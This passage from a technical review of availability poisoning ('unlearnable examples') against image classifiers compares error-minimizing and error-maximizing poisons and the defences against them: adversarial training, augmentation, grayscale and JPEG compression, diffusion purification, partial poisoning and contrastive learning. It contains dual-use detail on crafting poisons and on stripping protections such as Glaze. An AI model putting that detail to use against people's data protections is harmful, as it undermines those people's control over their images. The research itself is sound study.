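| 2/255 | 92.37 | 68.91 | 72.52 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 64.50 | 66.62 |
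| 8/255 | 84.79 | 58.27 | 53.12 |

Adversarial training defeats both of the original poisons on CIFAR-10, but error-minimizing noise requires a larger radius and leaves a larger loss in accuracy. Against the error-maximizing poison, training at a radius of 1/255 reaches 92.16%, only 2.5 points below ordinary training on clean images. Against error-minimizing noise, the best result in the sweep is 88.62%, a loss of six points.

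The robust versions push the victim toward training at a radius of 8/255, where the bound applies. Even if this defence completely removed the poison, the victim would lose about 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than 27 on the ImageNet subset. Training would also take longer, because a ten-step attack requires about 11 gradient computations per batch instead of one.

A victim who does not know which poison is present also has to choose the radius. Clean validation images would make that choice fairly easy. With only poisoned validation images, the victim would probably choose radius 0, which is ordinary training, because a network trained that way scores almost perfectly on them.

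## Data augmentation, compression and purification

A victim who wants to avoid adversarial training can alter the images in a simpler way. Data augmentation randomly changes each image every time the network trains on it. Most of the experiments described so far already used random crops and flips. The two 2021 papers also tested stronger augmentations on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent.

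| Operation | What it does | Error-maximizing, class-targeted | Error-minimizing, sample-wise | Error-minimizing, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of these | | 7.25 | 19.93 | 16.42 |
| Cutout | blanks out a random square | 8.11 | 19.30 | 14.62 |
| CutMix | pastes in a patch of another image and mixes the labels | 10.09 | 22.40 | 16.19 |
| Mixup | blends two whole images and their labels | 15.86 | 58.51 | 17.63 |
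| Gaussian smoothing | averages each pixel with its neighbours | 11.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Fast AutoAugment | changes contrast, brightness and sharpness, rotates, and applies Cutout | not tested | 42.70 | 22.89 |

The error-maximizing poison looks much more resistant than sample-wise error-minimizing noise, but the comparison is not controlled. The two groups trained their victim models with different schedules and tested only three of the same operations. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* also crafted its poison through differentiable augmentation, which may have given the poison an advantage.

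The largest gap in the table, under Mixup, also shrinks in later experiments. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise left accuracy at 32.83% in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) and at 31.14% in *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of nine poisons and a dozen countermeasures. Both figures are far below the original 58.51%. *APBench* reports 15.46% for the error-maximizing poison, which is almost unchanged. The error-maximizing poison's advantage under Mixup therefore falls from 43 points to about 16.

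Class-wise noise resists augmentation better than sample-wise noise, but only while all images of a class share one pattern. When Huang and colleagues mixed two class-wise patterns, Fast AutoAugment raised accuracy from 25.41% to 56.20%, above the 42.70% for sample-wise noise. Accuracy also rose, from 26.42% to 50.60%, with a shared 24-by-24-pixel patch at a random position in each image.

### Grayscale and JPEG compression

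Liu, Zhao and Larson's method, image shortcut squeezing, compresses the training images before the victim trains on them. The victim can convert them to grayscale, save them as low-quality JPEGs, or reduce the number of levels for each colour value. JPEG compression had already been tried against test-time attacks, and *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reports that it often undid small adversarial perturbations but failed on larger ones.

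Both groups tested the two families under one protocol, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table also includes Qin and colleagues' results for hypocritical perturbations. All figures are clean test accuracy in percent.

| Experiment | Poison | Untreated | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhao and Larson | error-minimizing | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 |
| | error-maximizing | 8.17 | 9.11 | 83.87 |
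| Qin and colleagues | error-minimizing | 20.78 | 92.03 | 80.72 |
| | error-maximizing | 6.27 | 11.01 | 84.08 |
| | hypocritical | 70.38 | 63.35 | 85.21 |

Grayscale conversion almost completely undoes error-minimizing noise but has almost no effect on the error-maximizing poison. No other simple treatment affects the two families so differently. The two research groups' figures agree to within two points.

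Grayscale conversion affects the two poisons differently. It replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, so if a perturbation raises red and lowers blue over some area, the changes largely cancel. Error-minimizing noise evidently depends on such colour shifts, which also tend to be low in frequency, meaning that neighbouring pixels change together. The error-maximizing poison remains effective because its signal is in fine texture, where brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

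JPEG compression works against both error-maximizing and error-minimizing poisons. According to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), JPEG separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then expresses each 8 by 8 pixel block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave. The rounding removes most of the fine detail, including the texture that the error-maximizing poison depends on.

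Rounding also explains why JPEG can remove smooth noise. Qin and colleagues used a quality setting of 10 out of 100, which, with the standard JPEG tables, rounds a block's average brightness in steps of 10 colour levels and its average colour in slightly larger steps. A poisoner limited to 8 levels cannot shift a block's average by a full step, so many shifts disappear. At a budget of 16 levels (16/255), the noise can exceed a step. JPEG restored accuracy under error-minimizing noise to only 55.96% at that budget, while grayscale conversion still restored it to 76.76%.

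Compression at this quality also damages the images, which probably explains why no victim model scored above 85.44% after JPEG compression on any of the benchmark's nine poisons. Ordinary training on clean images reached 94.32%. JPEG still did about as well as adversarial training, which reached 82.51% on error-minimizing noise and 79.92% on the error-maximizing poison in the same benchmark.

Reducing the colour depth helps more against the error-maximizing poison than against error-minimizing noise. With two bits (four levels) per colour value, accuracy was 70.75% on the error-maximizing poison and 37.94% on error-minimizing noise. A likely reason is that the smooth shifts in error-minimizing noise still push some pixels in an area over a rounding boundary, all in the same direction, so a network can detect them by averaging over the area. The texture of the error-maximizing poison is too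 fine for this averaging to work.

### The crafting model matters more than the sign of the loss

The difference in colour and frequency could come from either the loss or how long the crafting model has trained. Liu, Zhao and Larson found that the noise had a higher frequency when the crafting model had trained for longer, whether the poisoner minimized or maximized the loss. Error-minimizing noise therefore seems to be smooth because its crafting model is still at an early stage of training.

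Hypocritical perturbations provide a direct check because they combine the error-minimizing loss with a fully trained crafting model. They behave like the error-maximizing poison: grayscale conversion lowers the victim's accuracy from 70.38% to 63.35%, while JPEG compression raises it to 85.21%. The test is less sensitive because this poison is weak to begin with. By contrast, robust error-minimizing noise uses a crafting model that starts from random weights, and grayscale conversion raised accuracy under that noise from 17.47% to 92.27% in the benchmark.

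So a victim who knows only whether a poison is error-maximizing or error-minimizing cannot tell whether grayscale conversion will work against it. To help error-minimizing noise survive the conversion, a poisoner could craft it with a more fully trained model, but the result on hypocritical perturbations suggests that the poison might then be much weaker.

### Limits of the benchmark

Grayscale conversion succeeds on CIFAR-10 but not on every dataset. The table gives Qin and colleagues' results for error-minimizing noise, in percent. They did not test the error-maximizing poison on these datasets.

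| Dataset | Clean training | Untreated poison | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.36 | 3.03 | 59.14 | 58.71 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.03 | 10.33 | 65.66 | 86.14 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.44 | 2.94 | 12.20 | 31.73 |

On the ImageNet subset, grayscale conversion recovers very little accuracy. The noise on these larger photographs may depend less on colour, but nobody has measured its frequencies in the same way.

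The benchmark's CIFAR-10 results confirm that ordinary augmentation does little against either family. Cutout left accuracy at 18.79% with error-minimizing noise and 9.88% with the error-maximizing poison, and CutMix left it at 22.28% and 14.21%. The Gaussian smoothing results, 14.71% and 7.88%, are uninformative. Qin and colleagues list a filter with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that is in pixels, as is usual, a neighbouring pixel gets about 10⁻²² times the weight of the central one, and the filter leaves the image effectively unchanged.

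That run also amounts to a second training run on untreated images. Its accuracy under error-minimizing noise is six points below that of the first. The runs differed in length as well as in their random starting points, since the settings specify from 50 to 300 epochs depending on the treatment. Differences of a few points between treatments therefore mean little, but the 81-point gap between the families under grayscale conversion is far larger than this variation.

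### Searching for the worst augmentation

Adversarial augmentation extends the idea of adversarial training to larger changes, such as new colours or contrast, which can exceed the poisoner's budget many times over without hiding what the picture shows. In UEraser, which Qin and colleagues also designed, the victim draws K random augmentations t₁, …, t_K for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

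minimize over θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum over k of L(f(tₖ(xᵢ + δᵢ); θ), yᵢ) ].

A network that relies on the poison has a low loss on images whose noise is intact, so choosing the augmented version with the highest loss tends to select one in which the augmentation has disrupted the noise. The augmentations include random, cloud-like changes in brightness and contrast, and shuffling the red, green and blue channels.

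In *APBench*, with K = 5, UEraser restored accuracy to 93.61% on error-minimizing noise and 79.05% on the error-maximizing poison. The channel shuffle may explain this gap, since it scrambles colour cues but leaves fine texture in place. However, in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) found that UEraser gave higher accuracy on the error-maximizing poison on three architectures.

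| Experiment | Victim | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 93.61 | 79.05 |
| Dang, Sura and Xiong | ResNet-18 | 83.88 | 88.39 |
| | ResNet-50 | 86.13 | 89.10 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 81.31 | 87.50 |

Qin and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, while Dang, Sura and Xiong trained for 200 with a lower learning rate and searched for the worst augmentation only during the first 50. They also added TrivialAugment, a general-purpose set of random image changes, to the operations. The order of the operations matters too. On error-minimizing noise, a poor order gave 69.24% and the best gave 83.88%, a difference about as large as the one between the families in *APBench*. UEraser clearly weakens both poisons, but these results do not show which of the two resists it better.

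Dang, Sura and Xiong's own method learns which augmentations to use instead of drawing them at random.

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images until it relies on the noise, then freeze it.
2. Adjust a policy over 17 or 18 operations by gradient steps that raise the frozen network's loss. Two penalties keep the altered image close to the original, one on its pixel values and one on its features in a separate network.
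3. Train a new victim on images altered by the learned policy, choosing the worst of several versions in the first 50 epochs.

With a ResNet-18 and error-minimizing noise, the learned policy reached 80.0%, compared with 77.29% for random choices from the same operations. Both were below UEraser's 83.88%. The paper gives the same 80.0% and 77.29% for the error-maximizing poison. This is probably a copying error, and it matters because the paper cites the 80.0% as evidence that the two poisons have a similar structure.

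The results for other victim models are more usable. On a ResNet-50, the policy learned from error-minimizing noise reached 83.09% on that noise and 83.17% on the error-maximizing poison. On a MobileNetV2, it reached 76.91% and 87.99%. On the ResNet-18, it reached 78.06% against self-ensemble protection, the error-maximizing variant that uses several checkpoints, which is close to its result on error-minimizing noise. A policy fitted to one family can thus work on the other, but it fails on some poisons outside both families. On autoregressive noise, it reached only 22.10%, while random choices reached 48.01%.

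A poisoner can prepare for a known treatment by including it in the crafting loop. Dang, Sura and Xiong argue that a learned policy is harder to anticipate than a short fixed list of operations, because it can shift to whichever ones the poisoner overlooked. They leave testing this to future work. Zhu, Yu and Gao propose a less compute-intensive substitute for full adversarial training, which combines strong augmentation with adversarial noise from a two-layer network.

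### Purification with generative models

Purification is meant to reconstruct the clean images before training. AVATAR does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing random noise step by step. The victim adds enough random noise to each poisoned image to obscure the perturbation but not the object, and the model removes the noise. Qin and colleagues ran the process from step 60 of 1,000.

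AVATAR restored accuracy to 87.75% on the error-maximizing poison and 75.62% on error-minimizing noise, the reverse of the order under grayscale conversion. The position of the noise probably explains this result too. AVATAR adds a little random noise, which masks fine texture, and its diffusion model then fills in texture typical of clean photographs. A smooth colour shift remains visible under the random noise and looks like ordinary variation in lighting, so the model is less likely to remove it. Accuracy on hypocritical perturbations was 85.94%, again close to the result for the error-maximizing poison.

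This defence depends on a model that has already learned from clean images. According to *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), AVATAR uses a diffusion model trained on the unprotected version of the dataset that the victim wants to clean. Someone who could train such a model would have little need for the poisoned copy. Another method reviewed there, D-VAE, needs no additional data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to separate the perturbation from the picture.

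BridgePure needs only a small number of clean images, but it also needs access to the poisoner's tool. Wang, Lu and colleagues consider public services such as Glaze, which artists use to protect their pictures. The victim submits a few unprotected images of the same kind as the protected ones and receives a protected copy of each, so every pair shows what the protection changes.

The victim then trains a diffusion bridge model on these pairs. An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise, whereas a bridge model starts from a given image, here the protected one, and moves in small steps toward its clean counterpart. To prevent the model from memorizing a small set of pairs, the victim first mixes random noise z into each protected image x′:

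x″ = √(1 − β) · x′ + √β · z,

where β sets the amount of noise. After training, the victim runs the entire protected dataset through the model. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested nine poisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including both original families, and report that the method can bring accuracy almost back to its level before protection.

BridgePure uses the same procedure for both families. Grayscale conversion and AVATAR work only if the noise has the right colour or frequency, but a bridge model learns the particular change from its training pairs, whether it is a smooth colour shift or fine texture. The victim has to train a new bridge model for each kind of protection.

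The pairs may still be more useful against error-maximizing poisons. An error-maximizing service can reuse its frozen crafting model, so new pairs will show the same kind of noise as the images already released. An error-minimizing service that trained a new crafting model for each upload could produce different patterns, and the new pairs would then reveal less about the older noise.

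## Poisoning only part of the training set

In most of the experiments so far, the poisoner perturbed every training image. A victim who also collects images from elsewhere trains on a mixture, and even a small clean portion raises accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues got 19.93% accuracy with sample-wise error-minimizing noise on all the images, but 86.85% with noise on 80% of them.

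That looks like a failure of the poison, but a network trained on only the remaining 20% of clean images already reaches 84.30%. Whether the poison has failed depends on its purpose. Someone protecting photographs wants the victim to gain nothing from them. Someone sabotaging a rival's dataset wants the poisoned images to spoil what the clean ones teach. One quantity helps with both questions:

net contribution = accuracy after training on the mixture − accuracy after training on the clean part alone.

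A value near zero means that the poisoned images are of no use to the victim, and a negative value means that they do harm. The value measures a net effect, so it could also be zero if the model learns both useful and harmful things from the images.

### A worked example from the 2021 papers

Both 2021 papers contain the necessary pairs of runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Coverage is the share of the training set that is poisoned.

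| Poison | Coverage | Mixture (%) | Clean part alone (%) | Net contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 | +0.63 |
| | 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 | +0.54 |
| | 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 | +2.13 |
| | 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 | +2.55 |
| Error-maximizing | 20% | 93.65 | 93.90 | −0.25 |
| | 50% | 92.20 | 92.48 | −0.28 |
| | 80% | 88.23 | 87.90 | +0.33 |
| | 90% | 85.34 | 82.30 | +3.04 |

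At 80% coverage, adding images with error-minimizing noise to the clean data raises accuracy by 2.55 points, or 2.93 if the noise is class-wise, while adding error-maximizing images raises it by only 0.33. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* concludes that its poison often pushes accuracy below what the clean data alone would give. This happens in half of its comparisons, all at coverages of 50% or less, but the losses are small, at most 1.59 points (on ImageNet at 50% coverage). At 90% coverage on ImageNet, the poisoned images add 2.63 points.

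Accuracies on the mixtures are not directly comparable because the two victims differed even without poison. Trained on 10,000 clean images alone, the victim in the error-minimizing experiment reached 84.30% and the one in the error-maximizing experiment reached 87.90%. This 3.6-point gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups trained their victims. At 80% coverage, the victims reach 86.85% and 88.23% respectively, so comparing the mixtures directly would reverse the ranking and make error-minimizing noise look stronger by 1.4 points.

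Subtracting the baseline does not completely remove this problem. At 80% coverage, an epoch on the mixture has five times as many weight updates as an epoch on the clean part. If both runs had the same number of epochs, some of the 2.55 points may come from longer training rather than from the poisoned images. A less thoroughly trained victim model has more to gain from the extra updates. If Huang and colleagues' baseline is lower because their model was trained less thoroughly, this bias makes error-minimizing noise look less protective than it is.

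The poisoned images improved accuracy much less than the same images would have without poison. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, 40,000 clean images would have raised accuracy by 10.65 points, from 84.30% to 94.95%. With error-minimizing noise, those images gave about a quarter of that gain. Error-maximizing images gave 5% of the gain they would have given clean when 80% of the training set was poisoned, and a quarter when 90% was.

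### Matched tests that disagree

Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested both families on mixtures of clean and poisoned data, using the same training procedure. They used augmented versions of the poisons, which are crafted with stronger image augmentations than the originals. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent.

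| Coverage | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing, class-targeted | Error-maximizing, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.9 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| 95% | 75.6 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| 90% | 82.2 | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| 80% | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.2 |

The experiment has no run on the clean part alone, so the net contributions are unknown. The differences between them can still be calculated, because the victims in each row have the same number of clean images and the same training, which makes the missing baseline cancel out. At 80% coverage, the class-targeted images contribute 2.2 points more than the error-minimizing ones. The 2021 figures give a gap of the same size in the opposite direction.

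The reversal may come from the stronger augmentation, which changes the poisons considerably. The augmented untargeted poison leaves accuracy at 29.7% at full coverage, compared with 9.6% for the original in the same paper, so it may be a weak poison. Weakness cannot explain the class-targeted result, because that poison is the strongest of the three at full coverage but is less effective than error-minimizing noise once 5% of the images are clean. Or the 2021 comparison may have been misleading, since it combines two papers with different baselines.

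A second matched test also favours the error-maximizing poison. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) compared the original versions of the two poisons, averaging over ten runs. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.2% with the class-targeted error-maximizing poison and 90.9% with error-minimizing noise. The order was the same on three other datasets, with gaps of one to two points, but it varied at 40% and 60% coverage.

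This test has weaknesses too. It used a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual one. Accuracy under error-minimizing noise also rose from 90.1% to 90.9% when the clean share fell from 40% to 20%, which is hard to explain. The original error-maximizing poison may well contribute a little less to a mixture than the original error-minimizing noise, but the results for the augmented versions show that this doesn't hold for the two families in general.

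### Why a few clean images restore so much accuracy

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* explains the recovery with gradients. Let L_c be the average loss on the clean images, L_u the average loss on the poisoned ones, and p the coverage. A small training step with learning rate η changes the clean loss by approximately

−η [ (1 − p) ‖∇L_c‖² + p ∇L_c · ∇L_u ].

The paper finds that the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, which makes the last term close to zero. The poisoned images then neither help nor hinder the network as it learns from the clean ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training on only the clean 40% of the images gave 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% with perturbations made almost no difference.

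On this account, the sudden drop near full coverage happens because the clean images run out. At 95% coverage, CIFAR-10 still has 2,500 clean images. The argument concerns the loss on clean training images, so it does little to show whether the network also learns useful features from the poisoned ones. The positive net contributions suggest that it sometimes does.

This is much clearer under adversarial training. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 data and on the clean part alone. The last three columns give the net contribution in points, including for their robust error-minimizing noise.

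| Training radius | Coverage | Clean part alone (%) | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | Robust error-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 40% | 90.31 | +1.63 | +1.31 | −0.09 |
| | 60% | 88.65 | +3.16 | +2.67 | −0.20 |
| | 80% | 83.37 | +7.77 | +8.11 | −0.39 |
| 4/255 | 80% | 79.41 | +9.69 | +8.63 | +8.68 |

At 80% coverage, replacing the poisoned images with clean ones would have added 9.00 points at the smaller radius and 10.10 at the larger. With either original poison, the victim still gets at least 85% of that gain. On CIFAR-100 at a radius of 2/255, poisoned images from either family add about 20 points, while robust noise limits the gain to 4.34 points. On CIFAR-10, robust noise eliminates the gain at 2/255 but reduces it only a little at 4/255.

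Poisoned images can still be useful for training even when accuracy is low with every image poisoned. With error-minimizing noise at a radius of 2/255, the victim reaches 71.43% accuracy when every image has the noise, 83.37% when trained on the clean fifth alone, and 91.14% when trained on the mixture. The network may learn useful features from the noisy images but need some clean ones to use them properly. Robust noise at 4/255 has a similar effect. Accuracy is only 48.16% when every image has the noise, but the noisy images still add 8.68 points in a mixture.

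Recent results support the same conclusion. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and varied coverage on CIFAR-10 from 10% to 100%. Error-minimizing noise added 6.64 points of accuracy at 80% coverage and 9.71 at 90%. Their own poison, BAIT, added 1.07 and 4.31 points at the same coverages. At 10% to 30% coverage, BAIT lowered accuracy by at most half a point. Accuracy under BAIT is 14.40% at full coverage but 71.88% when a tenth of the images are left clean. They did not test an error-maximizing poison.

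*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) also compares training on mixtures with training on only their clean parts, and reports that existing methods protect less well at partial coverage. With its own method, FUSE, accuracy stays closest to the clean-only level at most coverages. For class-wise noise on ImageNet, *SoK* (2026) finds that the error-minimizing version protects the data only when coverage is high enough, while another method, PUE, loses less protection as coverage falls.

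The main conflicting result comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose poison raises the estimated Bayes error. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, training on the clean half of the data alone gives 91.16% accuracy, and adding the poisoned half lowers it to 69.68%. This 21.48-point drop is far larger than either original family causes in the 2021 experiments. Zhang and colleagues also report that their accuracy drops exceed those from Huang and colleagues' noise by only 8% on average, which seems to imply that this noise also did serious damage in their mixtures. Huang and colleagues found no such damage, so the training set-up may be responsible. The result needs replication before it can count against the other findings.

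### Protecting one class or one person

Poisoning a random part of the training set leaves some clean examples in every class. Huang and colleagues also tested adding noise to every bird image in the training set and no others. These images make up only 10% of CIFAR-10, and poisoning a random 10% has almost no effect. But with class-wise noise on the birds, the trained network put almost all clean test birds in other classes. Sample-wise noise was somewhat less effective.

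The network mistook birds for other classes but rarely made the reverse error. This is what one would expect if it had learned to associate the label "bird" with the noise. A clean bird image lacks the noise, so the network would assign it to whichever other class it most resembles, and nothing in a clean cat image would suggest "bird". *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* finds the same asymmetry with FUSE, both when only birds are poisoned and when several classes are.

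Huang and colleagues also protected four classes together (airplane, car, ship and truck) with noise made on ImageNet. The network could not recognize those four but performed no worse on the other six. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since losing one class out of ten lowers it by at most ten points.

An individual's protection therefore depends on how much of their own class is poisoned, not how much of the whole dataset. In a face recognizer, each person is a class. The face experiments showed for both families that someone who poisons all their photographs can become unrecognizable while the model still works for everyone else. If the training set also includes clean photographs of that person, the model can learn the face from those. Neither 2021 paper repeats the bird experiment with an error-maximizing poison, so it is unclear whether that kind of poison would also cause errors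 in only one direction.

The protection is much weaker against face verification, in which a system compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. In Huang and colleagues' face experiment, verification still worked well on the 50 protected people, though less well than on the others, because the network had learned from everyone else's pictures to extract facial features that also apply to new faces. Verification broke down only when they added noise to the entire training set, which reduced the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

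### An attack designed for mixtures

Yu and Sakuma tried to make a poison that does real harm when only part of the training set is poisoned. They argue that the usual two-level objective conflicts with itself once the victim has clean data, because training lowers the loss on clean images while the poisoner tries to raise the loss on images from the same distribution. Their parameter matching attack instead tries to steer the victim's model toward a particular set of bad weights.

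1. Train a "destination" model on clean images together with the poisoner's own images, giving the latter random wrong labels.
2. Alongside it, train a second model on the same clean images and the poisoner's perturbed images, with correct labels.
3. After each update, use PGD to change the perturbations so that the second model's weights move closer to those of the destination model.

With θ′ for the destination weights and θ for those of the second model, the quantity to minimize at step t is

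‖θ′ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁‖² / ‖θ′ₜ₊₁ − θ′ₜ‖².

The denominator keeps the objective from shrinking as the weight updates get smaller. The poisoner can use other images of the same kind instead of the victim's clean images. The table gives a ResNet-18's percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in that setting.

| Budget | 20% coverage | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
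| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

Yu and Sakuma call this the first availability attack to lower performance by more than 30% when only part of the training set is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it does so with 60% or 80% of the set poisoned, but at 40% the drop is about 22 points. They also measure the drop from 94.1%, the accuracy after training on an entirely clean dataset, so it includes the effect of having fewer clean images as well as the harm the poisoned images do.

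When the poisoner knows the victim's clean images and poisons 80% of the training set, accuracy is 57.8%. The proper baseline is training on the clean 20% of CIFAR-10 alone, which gave 84.30% and 87.90% in the two 2021 papers. Adding the poisoned images therefore lowers accuracy by roughly 26 to 30 points. Differences in training could shift that gap by a few points but could not account for it.

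This requires a budget of 25/255, which lets any colour value change by up to a tenth of its full range, well beyond what researchers usually treat as imperceptible. At the usual budget of 8/255, the victim reaches 90.9% accuracy when 80% of the training set is poisoned. That is higher than either 2021 victim reached when trained on the clean 20% alone, so there is no sign of harm from the poisoned data.

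Adversarial training does little against the attack, raising accuracy at 80% coverage from 57.8% to 65.4%. A victim who tracks where the images came from can defend better by training a separate model on each source and testing them all on clean images. The model trained on the poisoned source does so badly that Yu and Sakuma could identify it every time. They point out that the victim would then discard those images, which would satisfy someone protecting their data but defeat a saboteur.

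## Contrastive learning and pretrained starting weights

Almost all the victims so far trained their models with labels, starting from random weights. A victim who suspects poisoning can instead learn features without labels or start from a network pretrained on other images.

In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two randomly altered views of the same image. SimCLR, a widely used version, minimizes this loss for each view i, whose partner is i′:

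−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z is a view's feature vector, sim measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all other views in the batch. The network learns similar features for two views of one image and different features for different images. The alterations are stronger than in ordinary training and include resized crops, colour changes and grayscale conversion. The victim uses labels only at the end, to train a linear classifier on the frozen network's features.

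Error-minimizing noise has two weaknesses against contrastive learners such as SimCLR. Its patterns help a network predict labels, but SimCLR must also tell apart images of the same class. SimCLR also trains on some grayscale views, and converting images to grayscale removes most of the noise's effect on CIFAR-10. The grayscale problem may matter more, because the noise also fails against SimSiam, which matches views of the same image without pushing different images apart.

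Wang and colleagues, whose augmented poisons appeared in the partial-coverage tests, used SimCLR to train a ResNet-18 on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 91.3% with clean images and 89.0% with the original error-minimizing noise. The original error-maximizing poison lowered it to 48.4% when class-targeted and 41.5% when untargeted, although neither version was designed for contrastive learning.

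A likely reason is that error-maximizing noise contains features of other classes, which a network can learn without labels. The linear classifier then attaches those features to the wrong labels. Hypocritical perturbations, which also use a frozen clean model but reinforce the correct label, left SimCLR at 86.9% accuracy. Using a fully trained crafting model is therefore not enough to make a poison work against SimCLR, though hypocritical perturbations are also weak against ordinary training.

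### The same change to both families

Wang and colleagues applied the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning when crafting both families of poison, but kept the ordinary supervised loss. They call the results augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) and augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP).

AUE trains its crafting model on augmented noisy images for 60 epochs. In each epoch, it updates every image's noise with five PGD steps, each of which lowers the loss on the correct label under a new random augmentation. AAP trains its crafting model on augmented clean images for 40 epochs, then freezes it. The poisoner then runs 250 PGD steps through random augmentations to push the model's prediction either toward the next class or away from the correct one.

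The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. In the contrastive columns, the victim trained the final linear classifier on poisoned images too.

| Poison | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 9.5 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
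| AAP, class-targeted | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| Error-maximizing, untargeted | 9.6 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 |

The change helped error-minimizing noise far more, lowering SimCLR's accuracy by 37 points, compared with about nine for either error-maximizing version. But the unmodified error-maximizing poisons still beat AUE on three of the four contrastive algorithms. Untargeted AAP is the strongest poison against most of these algorithms, although it is weak under supervised training.

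The order reverses on datasets with more classes. The next table compares AUE with class-targeted AAP, and its contrastive columns give the highest accuracy among the four contrastive victims.

| Dataset | Supervised, clean | AUE | AAP | Contrastive, clean | AUE | AAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 67.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 53.5 | 7.1 | 18.7 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 28.4 |
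| Mini-ImageNet | 66.2 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 57.6 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.8 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 65.8 | 7.5 | 24.8 |

AUE leads under supervised training partly because strong augmentation weakens AAP. On Mini-ImageNet, the original class-targeted poison reached 11.5%, much closer to AUE's 8.7%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 3.2%, lower than both augmented poisons. Fu and colleagues' copy of the same attack got down only to 13.75%, which adds to the doubts about that copy and their CIFAR-100 ranking.

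### Why stronger augmentation helps

Wang and colleagues also strengthened the alterations one at a time. The table gives SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Strong alterations during crafting | AUE (%) | AAP, class-targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.5 | 52.3 |
| colour changes only | 79.4 | 52.9 |
| grayscale only | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| resized crops only | 88.7 | 44.9 |
| all three | 52.4 | 39.1 |

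Grayscale conversion accounts for most of the improvement in AUE but does almost nothing for AAP, which benefits mainly from resized crops. This fits the earlier evidence on colour and texture. Noise that has to work in grayscale cannot depend on colour shifts, and AUE has finer patterns than the original error-minimizing noise. AUE also withstands grayscale conversion by a supervised victim, whose accuracy stays at 18.2%. Error-maximizing noise already depends on brightness texture, so it has more to gain from being crafted on images at different scales.

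Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation. When they trained a supervised network with the image alterations used in contrastive learning, its contrastive loss fell along with its cross-entropy loss. They also prove that, in a simplified model with one negative example per image, a low supervised loss puts an upper bound on the contrastive loss with high probability. A supervised model can therefore partly replace a contrastive one for crafting poisons.

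To measure how a poison changes the learned features, they use two quantities. For a network g with feature vectors of length 1, and random alterations π and τ:

alignment = average of ‖g(π(x)) − g(τ(x))‖²

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖g(π(x)) − g(τ(z))‖²)

Alignment compares two views of the same image, while uniformity compares views of randomly chosen images. For each quantity, the gap is its value on clean images minus its value on poisoned ones. A large gap suggests the two sets of images have different features, so a linear classifier fitted to the poisoned set may fail on the clean one.

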